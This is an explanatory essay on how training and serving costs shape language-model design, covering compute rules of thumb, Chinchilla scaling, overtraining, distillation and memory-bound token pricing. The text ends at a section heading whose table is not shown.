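# How the Cost of Serving AI Models Shapes What Companies and Governments Build

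## How the costs of training and running a language model are counted

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and its developer pays both to train it and to run it. Training happens once, over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips. Running the model, which engineers call inference or serving, takes much less computation for each answer but continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models, so their serving costs grow with their sales. A government laboratory that trains a model for its own staff has the same two expenses, but in very different proportions.

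Two developers with identical sets of chips may have reason to build different models if one will serve millions of paying users and the other a few hundred analysts. Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, and forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on models that companies built for sale. If a government has reason to build differently, those laws and forecasts could be a poor guide to what it has. To work out whether the two developers should build the same model, we need to count training and serving in the same unit.

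### Two rules of thumb

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that a token in Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, covers 3.94 characters of English on average. A model uses its parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts, to compute a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far.

The standard measure of how badly a model predicts text is its loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text, so lower is better. Loss is a decent proxy for the quality buyers care about. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models and found that loss closely tracked their average score on a broad set of tests.

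The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the approximations that most of the field still uses. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. It multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running total, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token. Training includes this forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to lower the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or 4N FLOP per token. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

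These are good approximations. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added up the operations component by component for six model sizes and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The main omission is attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones and takes more computation as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, attention adds about 4% to the 2N figure for Llama 3.1 405B at 8,000 tokens, the length Meta used for the main stage of training, and about two-thirds at the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens. The 2N rule is therefore accurate enough for short requests but undercounts the computation needed to answer questions about a very long document.

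A sparse model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. For such a model, N in both rules is the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses this convention to estimate the training compute of published models.

### Llama 3.1 405B as an example

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a useful example because it is dense and Meta published the numbers the calculation needs. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. Meta ran up to 16,384 chips at once and got about 400 trillion useful operations a second from each, about 41% of the hardware's theoretical maximum. With all the chips running at that rate, training would take about 67 days without interruption.

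Serving the model takes 2 × 405 billion, or 810 billion, FLOP per token. At that rate, serving has used as much compute as training after about 47 trillion tokens, three times the number in training. The factor of three holds for any model. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, serving T tokens takes as much compute as training when 2NT = 6ND, which simplifies to T = 3D. T includes both the user's text and the model's reply.

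Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that one of the two developers has ten million users who each go through 10,000 tokens a day, and the other has 300 analysts who each go through 100,000. The first would bring Llama 3.1 405B to the break-even point in about fifteen months, while the second would need more than 4,000 years. But a small organisation can still be a heavy user. If each analyst had a set of AI agents that together processed 10 million tokens a day, the second developer would break even in 43 years.

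For companies, serving was a large share of the total even before chatbots became popular. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that inference took 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. That figure covers all of Google's machine learning, so it doesn't translate directly into FLOP for one language model. FLOP don't translate directly into money either, because the price of a served token also depends on memory and on how many requests the chips handle together.

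Lawmakers also use counts of training FLOP. A training-compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which a law or agreement imposes duties or limits. The familiar values are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and Llama 3.1 405B falls between them. Because 6ND multiplies parameters by training tokens, very different models can have the same training FLOP. A model with 289 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens and one with 29 billion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens both use about 10²⁵ FLOP, but the smaller model needs a tenth of the computation for each token it serves.

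### Splitting a training budget between size and data

Those two models cost the same to train, so which one is better depends on how best to divide a fixed budget between parameters and tokens. Researchers have given two answers.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, advised developers to put most of any increase in their training budget into model size. They estimated that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of the budget, and the amount of data as only the 0.27 power. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the budget should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) describes this advice as influential in setting the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and of several later models.

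Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, reopened the matter in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split by three methods. One of the three was to fit a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, because even a perfectly trained small model can't capture everything. B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The first of these added losses shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, both more and more slowly.

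For a fixed compute budget, 6ND, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in data. Because the two exponents are about equal, the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of the budget. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

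By that standard, the large models of the time were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The table applies the two rules of thumb to models that Hoffmann and colleagues list, and adds Llama 3.1 405B for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP (6ND) | FLOP per token served (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 350 billion |
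| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 560 billion |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1,060 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 810 billion |

Chinchilla was the test of the new advice. DeepMind gave it about the same training budget as its earlier model Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a newer training algorithm, so the split may not deserve all the credit, and two runs are a thin basis for a law. Still, the result is what the formula predicts. With the constants as later researchers corrected them, Gopher's penalties come to 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data, which is lopsided.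 Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.08, for a total loss of 1.97 against Gopher's 2.00. (Three hundredths sounds like nothing. Most of the loss is E, however, which no model can reduce.)

*Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, corrected DeepMind's formula. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. The constants it produced implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which was inconsistent with both the Chinchilla model and DeepMind's other two methods. The refitted formula, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

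Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and the 2020 one to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. That explanation has not held up well. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the gap to two choices by Kaplan and colleagues, who studied small models and left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song imposed the same two conditions on DeepMind's formula, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. Porian and colleagues investigated the gap experimentally. They first reproduced the older result, with an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset. Counting the computation in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up at the start of training lowered it to 0.60.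 Tuning the training settings separately for each model size then brought it to 0.50, in line with DeepMind, without any learning-rate decay. The two accounts differ in detail, but both support DeepMind's result.

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on the data and training method, and it is often not 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used, so the original experiments do support the figure. By contrast, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports a best ratio of about 4.6 in small runs. Meta's experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3 model, or about 41 tokens per parameter, where a ratio of 20 would have meant roughly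 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. The Llama Team also found that the curve of loss against model size gets flatter around its lowest point as compute budgets grow, so a model slightly larger or smaller than the best size performs almost as well.

Kaplan and Hoffmann both looked for the compute-optimal split, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Neither included the cost of serving in that calculation, though Hoffmann and colleagues noted as a side benefit that a model a quarter of Gopher's size is cheaper to run. Sardana and colleagues include serving by adding 2N FLOP for every token the model will process over its lifetime. They find that the Chinchilla split remains close to the best one as long as those tokens are far fewer than the training tokens. That is true for the developer with three hundred analysts at 100,000 tokens a day, but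 not for the developer with ten million users.

Most published models now appear to be overtrained, meaning that they are trained on more data than is compute-optimal for their size so that a smaller model reaches the same quality. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected data on 257 models whose makers disclose both parameter counts and training tokens. Among the dense models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter, about fifty times the Chinchilla ratio.

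## Why heavy use favours smaller models trained on more data

A developer that follows the Chinchilla split gets the best model its training budget can buy. A company that sells access has a slightly different aim. It wants a model of a given quality, and it wants to pay as little as possible for training that model and then running it. Sardana and colleagues, at the software company Databricks, turned DeepMind's problem round to fit that aim. They held the loss fixed and looked for the number of parameters N and training tokens D that minimise

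6ND + 2N·D_inf

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its whole life, counting both prompts and replies.

The number of parameters appears in both terms, and the amount of training data only in the first. Shrinking the model by 1% therefore saves 1% of the whole bill, while adding 1% more data raises only the training part of it. In the loss formula, shrinking the model by 1% adds about 1% of αA/N^α to the loss, and adding 1% more data removes about 1% of βB/D^β. At the cheapest combination, the developer can't save anything by trading a little size for a little data. This is true when the ratio of the two effects on the loss equals the ratio of the two costs:

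(αA/N^α) / (βB/D^β) = (6ND + 2N·D_inf) / 6ND

which simplifies to

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

If nobody uses the model, D_inf is zero, the bracket equals 1, and the condition matches Chinchilla's. The bracket reaches 2 at the break-even point, where served tokens are three times the training tokens. As use grows, the two sides balance only if the penalty for small size is well above the penalty for limited data, so the best model has fewer parameters and more training text. The equation has no general algebraic solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

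Suppose a company wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues find that it should train a 7-billion-parameter model, which saves 17% of the total compute. By their formula, the smaller model needs about 1.24 trillion training tokens, compared with 577 billion for the larger one, so it takes 16% more compute to train. But it uses only slightly more than half as much compute per served token, so its total compute is lower after about 590 billion served tokens.

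The effect depends heavily on volume. At 100 billion served tokens, the best replacement for a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model has 6 billion parameters and is trained on 1.18 times the data. At 10 trillion served tokens, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data can replace a 30-billion-parameter one and save 28%.

### How fast the price of a smaller model rises

The same formula gives how much more training a smaller model needs to match a compute-optimal one. The table uses the constants that Sardana and colleagues took from DeepMind (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.336, β = 0.283). Its ratios are the same for compute-optimal models of any size. The last column gives the lifetime use at which each size becomes the cheapest choice, as a multiple of the compute-optimal model's training tokens.

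| Parameters, relative to the compute-optimal model | Training tokens needed for the same loss | Training compute | Served tokens at which this size is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1.4 | 1.03 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 1/4 | 11.6 | 2.9 | 76 |
| 1/8 | 850 | 106 | 32,000 |

Halving the model's size adds about a fifth to the training compute and halves the computation for every token served afterwards. Halving it again adds far more training compute, which only a very heavily used model would justify. Just below a tenth of the compute-optimal size, the formula implies that no amount of training text could make up for the model's smallness, because the penalty for size alone is larger than the original model's penalties for size and data combined.

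These constants come from the DeepMind fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. They imply about 44 training tokens per parameter for a 13-billion-parameter model, while the corrected constants imply 20. The correction increases the extra training compute that a smaller model needs. A model half the size now needs 2.5 times the data and 1.26 times the training compute, a model a quarter of the size needs 18 times the data and 4.5 times the compute, and the formula breaks down at about a seventh of the size. But the correction also strengthens the case for moderate shrinking, because the compute-optimal model is trained on fewer tokens and serving is therefore a larger share of its lifetime compute. With the corrected constants, the company that expects to serve 2 trillion tokens should replace its 13-billion-parameter model with one of about 6 billion, which saves 29%.

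Minimising dollars instead of FLOP favours even smaller models trained on more data. Chips that write a reply one token at a time can spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 1% of their theoretical speed when writing replies and 50% when training or reading prompts. Suppose a company wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and serve 5 trillion tokens. Training a 16.4-billion-parameter model on 3.27 trillion tokens minimises FLOP, saving 16%. Training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 12.1 trillion tokens minimises cost, cutting the bill from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. The 1% assumption is low for a busy service, since chips work more efficiently when they handle many requests at once. The right size for a large company is therefore probably between these two.

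### Do small models keep improving?

All of this relies on a formula that DeepMind fitted almost entirely to runs of fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. The 8.6-billion-parameter model above would need 1,400 tokens per parameter. Before 2024, it was unclear whether small models keep improving for that long. In 2023, the researcher Harm de Vries suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model, however long it was trained.

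Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, using from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter without repeating any text. Loss kept falling throughout that range. Between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, it fell at similar rates for each additional FLOP, so long training runs weren't noticeably less efficient at the margin than ordinary ones.

Only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, though. The next size up stopped at 1,000, the 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run at 20. The lack of a plateau also doesn't rule out a minimum size. In the formula, a small model's loss also keeps falling with more data, but towards a limit that may be above the larger model's loss.

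The experiments also showed that the usual method, which fits the loss formula only to runs of ordinary length, overstates how much a small model gains from extra text. Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula first to their shorter runs alone and then to sets that included longer and longer ones, and the curve became flatter as they added long runs. No version fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. The table's figures for a quarter and an eighth of the compute-optimal size are therefore probably too optimistic. The figures for a half are safer, because they are closer to the range in which researchers have tested the formula.

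### Repeated attempts at one problem

Sardana and colleagues treat each served token only as a cost, but developers now also use serving to improve a model's answers, by letting it reason at length or try the same problem many times. The extra computation spent on a problem after training is called test-time compute. Each attempt costs less with a smaller model, so developers can run more of them on the same budget. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how a developer should train a model for this kind of use, and they call their answer Train-to-Test scaling.

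They give the developer two separate budgets. Training must satisfy 6ND ≤ C_train, and k attempts at a problem must satisfy 2Nk ≤ C_inf, where C_inf is the compute allowed for each token of the answer, across all the attempts together. A model of half the size therefore gets twice as many attempts. The simpler of their two methods adds a term for the attempts to the familiar formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

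L is now based on the probability that at least one of the k attempts is right, and G and γ are two more constants to estimate from experiments. If the developer spends both budgets in full, the loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

This condition resembles the one for serving. The last term is the value of slightly more attempts, and it pushes the best model towards fewer parameters and more data, just as D_inf did. But D_inf includes every token for every user, whereas C_inf applies to a single problem. The push towards small models is therefore the same for a developer with three hundred users as for one with ten million, if both allow the same compute per problem.

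The second method predicts accuracy directly, so it must account for differences in difficulty between questions. If a model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, ten attempts will produce at least one right answer on about 65% of questions. If it has a 20% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, it still averages 10% on a single attempt, but ten attempts will produce a right answer on only about 45% of questions. Roberts and colleagues therefore estimate how a model's chances are spread across questions, and how that spread changes with the model's size and training.

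Roberts and colleagues fitted both methods to 106 checkpoints (saved models) with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from Porian and colleagues' experiments and trained the other 21 themselves, far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. They used eight tasks simple enough for such small models, four from existing benchmarks and four that they generated with larger models. Both methods recommended much smaller models and much longer training than Chinchilla does. When fitted to only the 85 older checkpoints and used to predict the results of the 21 new ones, the first method had an average error of 2.8% and the second 8.4%. Both tended to predict better results than the new models achieved.

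In direct comparisons with equal budgets for training and for answering, the best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter model scored 27.3%. The answering budget allowed the small model 27 attempts and the large one two. By the 6ND rule, the small model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the large one on about 20.

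Some of the other comparisons are weaker. On five of the tasks, the conventional model had 901 million parameters, so the training budget allowed only about 5 tokens per parameter, and the model could make only one attempt. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%, so the win is not very informative.

The largest of these models used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in training. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times as much, and leave tests at larger scale to future work. Their measure of success also favours small models, since it counts a problem as solved if any one attempt is right. That makes sense when a computer can check the answers, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass tests. It makes much less sense for a legal memo, because someone would have to read all 27 drafts. Repeated attempts also don't help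 with problems that a small model has no chance of solving. Train-to-Test scaling is good evidence that planned repetition should change how developers train small models for easy tasks. For frontier models working on hard problems, it supports a change in the same direction but doesn't establish how large that change should be.

### What holds overtraining back

The Chinchilla formula assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, and Sardana and colleagues explicitly assume the same. That assumption fails at the scale of the largest models. By the table's ratios, a model half the size of the one that Meta's experiments recommended for Llama 3.1 would need 40 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. A model a quarter of the size would need 191 trillion, about twelve times the text that Meta used. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio of training data to active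 parameters rose 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A developer that runs short of text can use it more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the standard 2023 result. About four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, further passes remain useful until about sixteen, and gains end at about forty. By those figures, the half-size version of Meta's model would be feasible because it would need fewer than three passes. The quarter-size version would need more than twelve because later passes teach the model less, which would put it well into the range of diminishing returns.

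More recently, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that repeating the training text past a certain point makes a model worse, and that the extra compute is better used to train a larger one. Their analysis adds a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Heavy use favours a smaller model, but a company with a great deal of compute and a fixed stock of text may have to build a larger one than it would choose based on serving costs alone.

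That point depends on the training method. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters from growing large. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, also matters a good deal. But its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters and its largest dataset had 3 billion tokens, so its results don't establish a precise limit for frontier models.

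A second difficulty arises in fine-tuning, when developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or learns a speciality. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much initial training can make the fine-tuned model worse. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers had published checkpoints from different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning for instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

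The proposed explanation is that a model becomes more fragile the longer it trains. In experiments on small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so at some point the growing damage outweighs the gains from extra training. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage, but they can also teach the model less of the new skill.

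A company that wants a small, cheap model may not train it long enough to see this decline. Springer and colleagues did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, it would begin in a 7-billion-parameter model at around 17 trillion tokens. The typical small model in Huang and colleagues' data was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, well below the level where OLMo-1B declined. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on three of the tasks, the best amount of overtraining fell somewhat but stayed far above the Chinchilla ratio.

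The fragility also seems partly avoidable. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the practice of making training steps smaller towards the end of a run, which they say leaves the model where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. They acknowledge that their account assumes dynamics that have not been definitively proven to hold for language models, but two experiments are consistent with it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained with constant steps on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the Chinchilla amount. Before fine-tuning, it did worse than the models it was compared with, but afterwards it did 0.7 points better than the best of them.

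In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took a similar model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and briefly trained it further with a method that seeks parameter values where small changes do less harm. Fine-tuning on mathematics then erased 31% less of the model's earlier ability than it did after ordinary extra training, and storing each parameter in only 4 bits did 40% less damage. The second result matters here because developers often store parameters in fewer bits to make serving cheaper, and a fragile model would lose some of that saving. Together, these findings suggest that developers have workable ways to limit the damage from fine-tuning, at least in small models.

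### Guessing the demand in advance

The developer also has to choose N and D before it has any users. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) argue in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* that the method is of little use because nobody can estimate a model's lifetime tokens in practice. They propose that developers instead set limits on size, training data and response time, and find the best model within those limits. They also point out that size is only a rough guide to speed, since models with the same number of parameters can differ by up to 3.5 times in response time. This is mainly because a model has to compute its layers one after another, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a shallow, wide one.

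The objection is fair, and market conditions strengthen it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A forecast of demand made before training could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Demand also depends on a model's quality. Sardana and colleagues assume that two models of equal quality attract the same use, but note that the smaller one may attract more because it answers faster.

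However, misjudging demand wastes less compute than one might expect, and overestimating it wastes less than underestimating it. The company in the earlier example trains a 7-billion-parameter model because it expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. If it serves only 200 billion, it will have used about 10% more compute than with the best choice of model. If it serves 20 trillion, it will have used about 34% more than with a model of just under 4 billion parameters. Companies that are unsure of demand thus have a reason to err on the side of small models, because the extra training compute is used only once, while a model that is too large uses extra compute on every token it serves.

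The condition can also be used in reverse to estimate how much use a developer expected. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which minimises total compute only if the model processes about 90 trillion tokens after training, or 190 trillion with the corrected constants.

### Distillation as a second route

Overtraining isn't the only way to get a small model of high quality. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Ordinary training shows a model only the token that actually came next in the text. A teacher supplies its probability for every token that might have come next. After "She poured herself a cup of", the text may continue with "tea", but a good teacher also gives high probabilities to "coffee" and "water" and almost none to "gravel". The student learns to match the whole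 list, so it gets more information from each position in the text. (Developers also use the word for training on text that a stronger model has written, which doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities.)

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, most of them at Apple, studied when this is worth doing. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. With the usual rules of thumb, the compute for a student with N_S parameters and D_S tokens is about

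6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The first term is the compute used to train the student. The second is the compute used to run the teacher, which has N_T parameters, over the student's text. The third is the compute used to train the teacher on D_T tokens. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, the second term is more than three times the first. A developer training several students can store the teacher's outputs and reuse them instead of running the teacher again for each one.

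Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation beats ordinary training only when two conditions hold. First, the student's budget must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training always catches up given enough text and compute. Second, the teacher must already exist or have some other use. A developer that wants one small model and has no teacher should train the small model directly.

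Beyond a certain gap in ability, a better teacher produces a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Busbridge and colleagues also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small, overtrained teacher is therefore as good as a large one with the same loss, and it is cheaper to run.

Distillation reduces the need to guess demand in advance. A company can train one large model, see how much people use it, and then make smaller versions sized to that demand. It may sell the large model too, or use it only to train the smaller ones, in which case customers never use the largest model the company has trained.

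## How memory and the number of users set the price of a token

A token that a model writes in a reply costs more than a token it reads in a prompt, sometimes more than ten times as much. The 2N rule gives the same cost for both because it counts only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch each parameter from memory before it can multiply by it, and when a model writes, the fetching usually takes longer than the multiplying.

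Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain why reading a prompt and writing a reply have different hardware limits. A model has the whole prompt from the start, so the chips can fetch a parameter once and use it on thousands of tokens. The model writes its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the parameters again for each token. Arithmetic speed therefore limits reading, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data from their own memory, limits writing. For this reason, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and on communication between chips as well as on FLOP per second.

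### One step of writing

Llama 3.1 405B can run on a server with eight H100s, an older NVIDIA chip. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the model fills 405 of the server's 640 gigabytes of memory. To write each token for one user, the chips read all 405 gigabytes, which takes about 15 milliseconds, and do 810 billion FLOP, which takes about 0.05 milliseconds. The user gets at most 65 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price, a million written tokens would cost about $68.

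The remedy is to serve many users together, in a batch. The chips still read each parameter once per step, but they use it for every request in the batch. A simplified version of Erdil's equations gives the time for one step as the larger of two quantities:

memory time = (P + b·K) / M

arithmetic time = 2·N·b / C

P is the size of all the parameters in bytes, b is the number of requests in the batch, and K is the size of one request's KV cache. M is the memory bandwidth, N is the number of active parameters, and C is the arithmetic speed. Each step produces one token per request, so dividing the step's time by b gives the chip time per token. The parameters' part of that time, P/(bM), shrinks as the batch grows. The other two parts, K/M and 2N/C, stay the same however many users there are.

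With 58 requests at once, Erdil's full model puts the cost of running Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s at $1.31 per million tokens instead of $68. Part of the saving comes from a drafting technique described below. The arithmetic also helps interpret Sardana and colleagues' assumption that chips reach 1% of their theoretical speed when generating tokens. On H100s, that speed corresponds to about three requests at once.

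The KV cache limits how many requests a server can batch together. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results in this cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every later token. Llama 3.1 405B stores about 260 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. At the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, the cache for one request takes up 33 gigabytes, and the server has room for only seven such caches alongside the parameters.

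Long texts also make each step slower. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of text, the chips read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token they write. That reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, and adding users doesn't reduce it, though better model designs do. By Erdil's figures, DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores about a sixth as much per token.

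### Nesov's ten-trillion-parameter example

In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, worked through the case of a much larger model, with 10 trillion total parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. These numbers are his guess at the size of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic has not published, so the result is an illustration and not Anthropic's actual cost. He assumes the model runs on a GB300 rack, an NVIDIA system of 72 closely linked chips with a total of about 20 terabytes of memory. Each chip can do 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at 8 bits and read 8 terabytes a second from memory.

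Reading a token takes 2 × 1.3 trillion FLOP, so reading a million tokens takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the chips reach 60% of their theoretical speed, this work takes 0.24 chip-hours and costs $0.79 at $3.30 per chip-hour.

For writing, Nesov fills half of the 20 terabytes of memory with parameters, at one byte each, and half with KV caches. He assumes 230 kilobytes of cache per token and an average of 500,000 tokens per request, so each request needs 115 gigabytes of cache and 87 requests fit. The chips read all 20 terabytes in every step, or 230 gigabytes per request, half for the request's own cache and half for its share of the parameters.

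He also assumes that each step yields three tokens per request. Developers do this by having the model, or a smaller one, draft several tokens ahead. The large model then checks the drafts together, reading its parameters only once. A million tokens therefore take 333,000 steps. At 70% of the theoretical bandwidth, those steps take 3.8 chip-hours, which cost about $12.50.

Writing a token costs 16 times as much as reading one, although both take the same number of FLOP. A step lasts about 50 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for the accepted tokens would take about 2 milliseconds at full speed.

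The difference matters even though models read far more than they write. Nesov assumes that 98% of tokens are input, based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Most of that input is text that the model has already processed and the company has kept in a cache, and he treats this cached input as free. On those assumptions, the 2% of tokens that the model writes account for 62% to 87% of the cost.

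The $12.50 is much less certain than the $0.79 because it depends on the size of the cache. Nesov's 230 kilobytes comes from his rule of thumb that cache size grows with the square root of the active parameters. He sets the constant between those of two published models. Llama 3.1 405B's constant would double the cache, while the constant for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model with a very compact cache, would cut it to a tenth. If caches still filled half the memory, the cost of writing would range from about $1.25 to $25. Shortening requests from 500,000 tokens to 50,000 would also lower the $12.50 to about $1.25.

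Erdil's calculation gives a smaller gap between the costs of reading and writing tokens. For short requests to Llama 3 70B, he estimates that chips use about 17% of their arithmetic capacity when writing and probably 50% or more when reading, so written tokens cost about three times as much. The two calculations are consistent, because long requests widen the gap. Reading a petabyte from memory costs 17 cents in Erdil's calculation and 16 cents in Nesov's, on chips one generation apart. This agreement supports Nesov's method but can't confirm his guesses about the model.

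### Why a cheap model needs many users at once

The table uses Nesov's model, rack and prices, and varies only the number and length of the requests. Costs are per million output tokens, and speeds are per user.

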